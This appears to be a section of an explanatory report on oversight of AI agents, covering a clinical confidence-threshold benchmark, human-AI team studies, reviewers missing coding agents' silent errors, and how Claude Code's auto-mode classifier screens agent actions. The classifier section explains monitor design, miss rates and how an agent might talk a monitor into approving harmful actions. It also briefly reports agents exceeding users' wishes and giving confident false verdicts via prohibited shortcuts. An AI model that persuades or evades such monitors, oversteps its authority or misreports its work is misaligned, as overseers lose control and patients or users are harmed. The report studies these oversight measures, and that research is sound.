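*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cases on which the group tested READY. The cases pair each of 25 questions with 30 patients from a database of real, anonymised hospital records. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, applies the relevant medical standard, and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", with a percentage for its confidence.

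The READY study used a random half of the cases to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test it. Answers at or above the threshold stood, and the rest were marked for clinician review. No clinician reviewed them, and the study assumed that 90% would end up right after review.

The table gives results for eight of the 16 systems at a target of 76%. Ranking quality is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The first two columns of figures come from the half used to choose the threshold, and the others from the test half.

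| System | Accuracy alone | Ranking quality | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Lowest *h* that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
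| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

The two systems mentioned earlier, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed review on 147 of the 375 test cases and Sonnet 5 on 111. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. Sonnet 5 could therefore decide more cases without review and still not let through too many errors.

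Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are nearly tied in accuracy only in the half of the cases used to choose the thresholds. Judging from the published breakdown by verdict, accuracy in the test half was about 75% for Sonnet 5 and 69% for GPT-5.4. On all 750 cases, *CliniCARE-Bench* reports 73.9% and 71.1%. The two systems therefore differ more in accuracy than the headline comparison suggests, although their ranking quality did differ in the half where their accuracy was nearly the same.

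Sonnet 5's lower bound shows how the calculation works when nobody has observed the reviewers. The system kept 264 test cases and got 83.7% of them right, with a lower bound of about 79.5%. The bound for the whole system is then

0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 82.6%

The calculation treats the 90% as fixed, so the result doesn't account for possible error in that assumption about the reviewers. It also treats the share of cases sent to review as fixed, though under the paper's own method it should vary with the sample. Fixing the share makes very little difference with these figures.

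GLM-5.2's estimate of 76.2% was above the target, but its policy failed the test because the lower bound was only 72.5%. The policy needed the least review, and even perfect reviewers could not have made it pass, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the cases. With a more cautious threshold, GLM-5.2 would have passed with 32.0% of cases reviewed.

By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, which left few possible thresholds. It met the requirement only under full review, meaning clinicians would have redone all its work.

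Comparing systems at a single target can also be misleading. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best ranking quality of all 16 systems, but it needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax-M3, which was equally accurate alone. This was because Qwen's nearest available threshold took it to 87.4%, far beyond what the target required. Organisations should compare the review each system needs across a range of targets.

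### How much depends on the reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other assumptions about *h*, choosing new thresholds each time. The table gives the share of cases sent to review. The first two systems have a target of 76%, and the last column is an average over all 496 combinations of system and target.

| Assumed *h* | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
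| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The gap between the two systems is 27 percentage points if reviewers are right 80% of the time, and less than two points if they are always right. The value of a good confidence signal therefore depends on how accurate the reviewers are. At 80% reviewer accuracy, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to review.

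*CliniCARE-Bench* offers some evidence about whether 90% is realistic for these cases. Three AI models set its reference verdicts, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases where all three disagreed. In a sample of 70 cases, clinicians' verdicts matched the reference in 64, or 91%. They matched in all 46 cases where the three models had agreed, but in only 18 of the 24 where the models had split two to one. In a separate set of 25 cases, pairs of clinicians agreed with each other 80% of the time. The clinicians worked from the models' reports rather than the full records, which may have raised their agreement with the reference.

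The cases an unsure agent escalates are probably more like the 24 than the 46. If reviewers were right on 75% of them, Sonnet 5's policy would still pass at the 76% target, but GPT-5.4's would not. GPT-5.6 Luna's would fail if *h* were even slightly below 89%. Only tests with real reviewers can show which of these outcomes to expect.

R is a weighted average of *a* and *h*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. In *Introducing READY*, an account of the study for a general audience, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu conclude that reliability can't rise above the human reviewer's accuracy. This is true of the study, where the accepted answers were never more than 90% right, but not of the hospital. There, pharmacists bring the reviewed messages to 95%, and the whole system reaches 96.8% because the messages they don't see are right even more often.

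### Testing a stricter definition and a different rule

An agent can reach the right verdict by an untrustworthy method. In one case, a patient with liver disease had abdominal fluid that nobody had tested for infection, so the right verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence from 78% to 100%, and seven of them claimed that infection had been ruled out. The other three gave the right verdict but had completed none of the steps that clinicians required for a proper investigation.

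Chatrath and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter definition of success, in which the agent must give the right verdict without taking a prohibited shortcut. The average review rate rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5's rate rose from 29.6% to 41.6% and GPT-5.4's from 39.2% to 46.9%. They write that this makes both systems undeployable, but their results show both passing. The rate for Gemini's two Flash models rose from about 38% to 100%.

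GLM-5.2 failed under the easier definition but passed under the stricter one, with a review rate of 44.8%. The stricter definition forced a more cautious threshold, which left a larger margin in the final test. A pass therefore means little unless the review rate is also known.

The researchers also used the saved runs to test a simple fixed rule that sends every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a clinician and applies the confidence threshold only to the rest. The rule needed slightly fewer reviews on average (48.9%, compared with 53.0% without it), although the researchers had expected it to waste them. At the 76% target, it cut GPT-5.4's review share from 39.2% to 31.2% and Sonnet 5's from 29.6% to 21.1%, and both still passed. The unclear verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for a yes or no.

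The rule works only while unclear verdicts remain less reliable. Confidence still helped to rank answers within each kind of verdict, so a policy that uses both verdict and confidence could do better than one that uses either alone. The hospital could check this on its saved drafts before choosing a policy.

### What saved runs can't test

The reviewer came in only after the agent had finished, so changing the threshold didn't change what the agent had done. The researchers could therefore compare hundreds of policies by applying each one to the saved runs, without running the agent again.

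Replay doesn't work if the policy interrupts the agent midway. Suppose the hospital's system pauses when a kidney test is missing and asks a pharmacist for the result. The saved draft was written without that result, so it can't show what the system would have written with it. The hospital would have to run the system again with a pharmacist, or a realistic simulation of one, answering. READY's method allows for this, but the clinical study didn't test it.

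Replay also can't test the human part of a policy, such as whether the on-call pharmacist answers within an hour. The hospital could test this with a live trial in which the policy runs as planned, but a specialist also checks every message before it reaches a patient. At two minutes each, checking 1,000 messages would take about 33 hours. The trial would measure *a* and *h* directly and show how many drafts miss their deadlines.

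The study's target of 76% was modest, since it allows almost one verdict in four to be wrong. By the time the target reached 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. By comparison, the hospital's drafts are 95% right before anyone reads them. A test of 375 cases would also be too small for a much higher target, because even a test with no errors would support a reliability of only about 99.2%.

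The test cases also limit what can be concluded from the results. The benchmark's designers deliberately included many unclear cases, so the mix isn't what a hospital would normally see. The same 25 questions appeared in both halves, so the results are evidence about new patients but not about new kinds of question. This matters because average accuracy ranged from 37% to 92% depending on the question. Two of the three models that set the reference verdicts, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 systems, which could have favoured them.

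Everyone credited on the READY paper is affiliated with Scale AI, which sells the evaluation services advertised in its *Generative AI Evaluation for Enterprise*. Its chief executive has made reliability the company's message, and said in Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026) that AI is often too unreliable for critical work. Scale AI therefore benefits if customers decide that ordinary benchmark scores aren't enough. In the paper's favour, it gives results for every system and reports the fixed rule that did better than expected.

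### What to retest after a change

A READY result applies to one version of the agent, one kind of work and one set of assumptions about review. Chatrath and colleagues set out what an organisation must redo when one of these changes. Applied to the hospital, their rules would look like this:

| What changes | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| The model, its prompt or its tools | Run the new version on the cases, choose a threshold again, and test it on unused cases |
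| The patients or kinds of message | Collect cases that represent the new mix, then do the same |
| The pharmacists, their workload or what their screen shows | Measure *h* again and recalculate R |
| The definition of a correct message | Score the saved drafts again if the records contain everything the new definition needs; otherwise run the system again |
| The target or the cost of a review | Recalculate from the saved runs |

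A recalculation may lead the hospital to change its threshold. If it makes that change after seeing the test results, it needs fresh cases to test the new policy.

When the hospital measures *h* again, it should allow for the size of the sample. If 228 of 240 reviewed messages are right, the estimate is 95% but the lower bound is about 92%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower bound in the formula as the cautious choice.

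They leave open how an organisation should notice that a retest is due. The hospital could update the formula regularly, using audits of unreviewed messages to estimate *a* and specialist checks of reviewed ones to estimate *h*. If *a* fell from 97.4% to 95% while *h* stayed at 95%, the pharmacists' results would look the same as before, but R would fall to 95%, below the 95.5% that the first test supported.

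## Do human reviewers improve the outcome?

To use READY's formula, a hospital has to know how often reviewed cases end up correct, and the clinical study assumed 90%. Experiments with people suggest that this figure varies a great deal. People usually do better with an AI's help than without it, but often worse than the AI alone.

### People advised by an AI

Most of the evidence concerns AI-in-the-loop systems, where a person decides with an AI's advice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the criteria, with 106 experiments and 370 results. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

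To combine scores measured in different units, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

They also applied a slight correction for small samples. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.2 is a difference of 2 percentage points.

People and AI working together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two. The first comparison shows what the AI adds when the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide. The second is more relevant to an organisation that could let the AI decide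 alone.

The second comparison gave different results for different kinds of task and ability.

| Experiments | *g* against the better of human or AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| People were better than the AI alone | 0.46 |
| The AI was better than people alone | −0.54 |

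Two tasks from a study in the meta-analysis, by Cabrera and colleagues, illustrate the last two rows. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is four percentage points lower than the AI alone.

Trusting the AI too much can stop people from improving on its accuracy, but it can't by itself explain why they scored below the AI on the hotel reviews. If they had accepted every one of its answers, they would have scored 73%. For every 100 reviews, they must have changed four more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. This explanation fits both results, though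 they did not test it.

The average is a poor guide to any particular system, because nearly all the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The baseline is also slightly too high when a person and an AI are about equally good, because the higher of their two measured scores is partly due to luck.

If a system escalates only some cases, the comparison should cover only the escalated cases, as in the hospital's break-even calculation. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis divided work like this, giving people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, but there were too few results to rule out zero.

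### Feedback and newer systems

One reply to the meta-analysis is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 papers and found that most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they had been right. People and AI together did somewhat better in experiments that gave this feedback, though the paper calls this difference tentative. When the AI gave explanations, the pair tended to do better than the better of the person or the AI alone if people also received feedback, and worse if they didn't.

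That is plausible, because it is hard to judge explanations without learning which ones accompanied wrong answers. But the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, and the paper recommends experiments that vary feedback directly. The reply also gives little reassurance to organisations that provide no feedback. The invented hospital's pharmacists rarely learn what happened to a patient after they released a message, so their conditions are closer to those in the experiments with worse results.

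Another objection is that the meta-analysis mostly covers older AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). They did worse than the better of human or AI alone, with a *g* of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results, about 9%, could be used for this second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

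The update found better results when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants.

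AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers, who were not independent of the project, checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent from a different model family largely agreed with the first, but the two could make the same mistakes. The update is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests, although its main result matches that of the conventional analysis.

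Literature reviews disagree about whether combining people with AI improves results. *Enhancing Intuitive Decision-Making and Reliance Through Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), which covers 84 studies, reports that people working with AI often do better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two performs best alone. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human involvement gives better results than either automated AI or clinicians alone. That review groups studies by theme and does not pool their results, so it can show that such successes exist but not how common they are. Human involvement may still help more in medicine than in other fields, because clinicians are more likely than the crowdworkers in many experiments to be better than the AI at part of the task.

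### AI that sorts cases for people

Breast screening combines the two designs. In standard European practice, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to a process in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

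The AI decides how many radiologists read each examination, and nobody has to approve that choice, so this part is HITL. Radiologists decide whether to recall a woman for more tests, with the AI's score and marks to help them, so that part is AI2L. The first part reduces the number of readings. For example, if a clinic has 1,000 examinations and the AI sends 100 to two radiologists and 900 to one, the radiologists do 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer.

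The trial's 2025 results showed more cancers detected in the AI group, with much less reading by radiologists. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so detecting more isn't necessarily better, and the 2026 results matter more. They cover cancers found between screenings, some of which the radiologists had missed. These cancers were no more common in the AI group.

The trial is good evidence for using AI to decide where a second reader is worth having. A radiologist still looked at every examination, so it isn't evidence for removing the only reader, as happens in the hospital, where nobody reads 760 of the day's 1,000 messages. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting from that of the AI's marks, which may have helped radiologists find cancers they would have missed.

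### Taking over from an AI agent

In customer service, a person may have to step in partway through a chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that chatted with customers about standard problems, and 345 to handle all their chats themselves. Of the 680,676 chats in the data, 5.8% were simple enough for the agent. Supervisors still handled their other chats themselves.

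Among the chats suited to the agent, those in the supervised group were about 15% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The analysis by day found no clear increase in the share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week, but a second analysis, by hour, found an increase of 2.5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues divided the agent's chats by how they had ended to see where the loss came from. Two algorithms monitored each chat. One handed it to the worker if the customer's request went beyond what the agent could do, and the other did so if the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers could also choose to take over. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a person in the control group had handled from the start. The paper gives changes in duration as logarithms labelled as percentages, and the table shows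 them as actual percentages.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected an upset customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

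When a person took over a chat after a technical problem, they could bring it up to the standard of the comparison chats, which a person had handled throughout, but it took longer. When a person took over after the customer was already upset, the result was much worse. Chats that workers chose to take over got ratings between those of the other two groups, and workers may have solved slightly more problems in them than in the comparison chats.

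Alibaba randomised the workers but not when they took over, so the differences between rows are less certain than the overall effects. Every customer in the second row had become upset, while the matched control chats include customers who started in a similar mood and stayed calm. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if the workers had handled these chats perfectly. A person also handled the control chats from the start, so a takeover that ended in a low rating could still have been better than letting the AI agent continue.

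In the last row, where nobody took over, ratings fell almost as far as when customers were visibly upset. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's style of communication, because these customers were no more likely to come back. Whatever the reason, a trigger based on frustration missed many dissatisfied customers, who were left with the agent.

The researchers also argue that workers gave up on upset customers, but effort fell only modestly. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after these handovers, compared with 10.0 after handovers for technical problems, and their messages showed less initiative in seeking information and offering solutions, as rated by an AI model. They contributed 43% of the exchanges in the whole chat, compared with 65%, partly because they joined later. Pay may have mattered as well, since workers earned a quality bonus for their other chats but not for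 the kind the agent could handle.

Supervision also affected the chats that the agent couldn't handle. Supervisors switched away from these chats to other customers less often, and the chats' ratings rose by 0.09 points. They made up 94% of the total, so this small gain outweighed the large loss on the agent's chats in the overall average. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster and the average rating was slightly higher, though the rise in rating could be due to chance. Evaluating only the agent's chats would have missed this benefit, but the overall average doesn't show how much worse some customers fared.

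### When a trigger should fire

Handovers for technical problems and those that workers chose came early in the chat, while handovers for upset customers came late. Frustration is a poor trigger because some of the harm has already happened by the time software detects it. A better trigger would detect what usually comes before frustration, such as a customer asking the same question twice or the agent repeatedly failing at the same step.

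Errors in an agent's work can take even longer to show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced failed agent runs and found that the gap between the original error and its visible symptom was typically 67% of the run. A reviewer who waits for the symptom would have to examine, and perhaps undo, most of the work.

Earlier triggers also produce more false alarms, so an organisation has to decide how many to accept. Suppose a pharmacist at the invented hospital currently rings patients who report a bad reaction. She could instead ring everyone who replies to a message with a question about the dose. If this adds 20 five-minute calls a day and finds two wrong doses before the patients take them, she spends an extra 50 minutes for each wrong dose found, which is probably a good use of her time.

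### Confident reviewers who missed errors

Early access to the work doesn't help if the reviewer can't find the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who each supervised a coding agent on six short Python programming tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that an automatic check caught, and in two it made an error that the check missed. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

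Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have been little help in identifying the bad code.

Most of them did make some effort to check. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the answer should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent error:

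| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did anything beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more in other ways. The largest drop was between the reviews that checked something and the reviews that checked something relevant. An organisation that records only whether reviewers ran a test would count 65 of the 71 reviews as diligent.

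Fixing rates rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants saw how their first solutions had done. This improvement fits the idea that feedback helps people learn to supervise AI, but every participant received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Participants' confidence did not become more accurate.

Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

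The 39% catch rate is a poor guide for other organisations. It varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and the participants, whose average age was 25, had little at stake. The agent also made an error in four of the six tasks. Most working systems make errors far less often, which could make those errors harder to catch.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for other information. Complacency, a closely related problem, is checking less because the machine is usually right. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey that found both in experts as well as novices, and found that training and instructions did little to prevent them. He also cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. That result may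 reflect automation bias, or the programmers may have known less about code they hadn't written.

Automation bias and the hotel-review result call for opposite remedies. If a hospital responded to missed errors by telling pharmacists to distrust the system, they might catch more of its errors but also overrule it more often when it is right.

Rare errors, like rare threats in airport luggage, are harder to catch, even for a reviewer who doesn't trust the system too much. This may be partly because reviewers learn from how often their suspicions prove right. Suppose an oddity, such as an unusual tablet size, appears in 80% of the hospital's faulty drafts and 10% of its sound ones. Of the 240 drafts that pharmacists review, 30 are faulty, so the oddity appears in 24 faulty drafts and 21 sound ones and is well worth investigating. If a better system left only three faulty drafts among the 240,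 the oddity would appear in about two faulty drafts and 24 sound ones. A pharmacist who investigated it would find nothing wrong more than nine times out of ten, and she might reasonably start to ignore it. Improving the system can therefore lower the share of errors that pharmacists catch, even if none of them becomes careless.

Fatigue is a different problem, because rest can help with it. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 study that links repeated checking of AI-written code to mental load and fatigue. Participants in their own sessions did better in the second half, so there was no sign of fatigue, but six tasks are far fewer than 240 reviews in a day. An organisation could tell fatigue and complacency apart by planting errors at different times. Shorter shifts should help if the catch rate falls towards the end of a shift and recovers the next morning, but probably won't if it falls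 during long runs of correct outputs at any hour.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Ghanem draws on Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as automation becomes more reliable, people take over less often, in harder situations and with less recent practice. The coding study offers indirect support. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So the ability to do the task mattered more than familiarity with the tool. One user in the researchers' earlier interviews said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. Neither this evidence nor the experiments in the meta-analyses can establish how quickly a professional's catch rate declines.

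### Conditions for useful review

Ghanem turns these problems into conditions that an organisation can check. Five of them concern the review itself.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without the AI, and practises doing so | Catch rate on planted errors when working unaided |
| Time | The deadline allows as long as a competent reviewer needs | Typical review time compared with the deadline; length of the queue |
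| Information | The reviewer sees the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain the system is | Share of decision records with missing fields |
| Judging first | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; how often the two disagree |
| Vigilance | The reviewer meets planted errors and a system whose reliability varies | Catch rate on planted errors over time; override rate compared with the system's error rate |

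He adds that reviewers should be independent of the team that builds or runs the system, and that someone should regularly test the power to halt it.

The list is a proposal, and Ghanem did not test experimentally whether meeting the conditions improves results. The studies above support the competence condition fairly well, given the differences between beginners and advanced programmers. The evidence on time is harder to interpret. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but fixing an error itself takes time. A very short review is a reason for concern, but a long one doesn't show that the reviewer looked in the right place.

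Even complete information doesn't ensure that reviewers catch an error. In five of the 71 cases, participants had produced evidence of the error but misread it. Typing activity is also a poor measure of how carefully someone is reviewing. People who fixed the errors spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so software that treats pauses in typing as inattention could flag the most careful reviewers.

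Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think about the problem first. He still presents the effect on reviewers as a hypothesis, which would be false if they missed the same machine errors in either order. Judging first also takes time, so the hospital's policy requires it only when the dose differs from the prescription or a kidney test is missing.

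Recording a reviewer's judgement before she sees the system's draft also helps to explain her mistakes. In the earlier example, pharmacists corrected 24 of the 30 faulty drafts they saw. Suppose each of the 30 had a wrong dose, and the pharmacists had entered the dose they expected before seeing the draft. If they had entered the right dose for 27 of them, they didn't know the answer in three cases and accepted the draft's wrong dose over their own correct one in another three. Better records or training might prevent the first three misses. For the others, the software could block any draft that contradicts the pharmacist's own dose until she has explained the difference. The early entries would also show whether pharmacists wrongly changed six sound drafts because they trusted a mistaken first judgement over a correct draft. If so, more distrust of the system would make that problem worse.

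## Can an AI take the reviewer's place?

Careful human review needs time, information and practice, and few organisations can supply all three for every output. Many now leave routine checks to an AI reviewer, a second model that reads each output or proposed action and then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

AI reviewers grew out of two earlier uses of models as judges. In training, developers use one model's preference between two answers, instead of a person's, as feedback to another model. In evaluation, researchers ask models which of two systems answers better. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a million pairs of answers, far too many for people to compare. A bad verdict in evaluation distorts a ranking, but one from an AI reviewer in a deployed system can cause that system to delete a file or send a wrong dose.

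The obvious attractions of an AI reviewer are speed and low cost. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built an AI reviewer for coding agents' commands. It typically took about three seconds per decision and cost about two cents per task. At that speed, it could read all 1,000 of the invented hospital's daily drafts in under an hour, while pharmacists would need 33 hours. The hospital would no longer need a trigger to pick out 240 drafts for review. Every faulty draft would be reviewed, and the result would depend on how many faulty drafts the AI caught and how many sound ones it blocked.

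### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one of the best-documented AI reviewers in everyday use. Claude Code used to ask for the user's permission before running most commands or changing files. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic changed this because users approved 93% of the requests and many stopped paying close attention.

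Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, sends most of these decisions to a second model, the classifier. In August it became the default for new sessions on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and it is now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Sessions set up for US health data still start with manual approval, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

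A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. They allow low-risk actions such as reading a file. As Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains, an organisation can add rules that always block an action or always ask a person.
2. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions.
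3. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons at length before deciding.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

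Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on real cases. When given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the input Anthropic chose, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that proposes to cancel a particular job found the job's name in a list or made it up.

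The March article measured each stage on two sets of real actions.

| | False-alarm rate, 10,000 ordinary actions | Miss rate, 52 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 10,000 actions came from the ordinary work of Anthropic's employees. The 52 came from sessions where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and either an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 also leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

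The second stage reduces false blocks but misses more dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over a million actions the second stage would prevent about 81,000 false blocks and let through about 104 more dangerous actions. That is worthwhile if a missed action does less harm than about 780 false blocks. A false block usually makes the agent retry once, so the second stage is probably worth using for ordinary programming, but it could easily be the wrong choice for an agent that can delete a customer database.

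An agent that reaches the limit of three blocks in a row is probably pushing repeatedly towards the same thing, because three consecutive false alarms would be very unlikely. Reaching the limit of twenty blocks in a session is weaker evidence, because 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 false alarms.

Other coding agents have similar reviewers. According to its documentation, *Auto Mode*, Qwen Code returns to manual approval after three consecutive blocks. The software also blocks an action if the classifier is unavailable. The hospital had to make the same choice about what happens to a draft by default when no pharmacist answers.

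### The classifier against 1,053 testers

For the August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

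The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The earlier cost calculations used the testers' rate for inattentive reviewers. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
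| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had checked every command the classifier allowed, they would have stopped six more, or 5% of those it missed. A person clicking through a long series of requests would therefore have added almost no protection.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed level. Automation bias and complacency would produce this kind of decline, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

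By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Like any acceptance rate, that figure is weak evidence of how much attention they paid, and the test is better evidence. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many of those for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach, but people evidently engage more with occasional plans than with frequent requests to run commands.

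There are good reasons to doubt that the result shows AI reviews better than people. Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if users trust it. Willison (2026), an independent developer, has asked for more independent confirmation of another safety result in the same announcement, and this result needs it just as much.

The testers also had no reason to care about the files in the practice environment, so they might have approved deletions they would never approve for their own company's data. But knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, and it is hard to say how far real users would differ.

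The comparison covers only catch rates, and a reviewer who blocked everything would score 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that the classifier doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different work.

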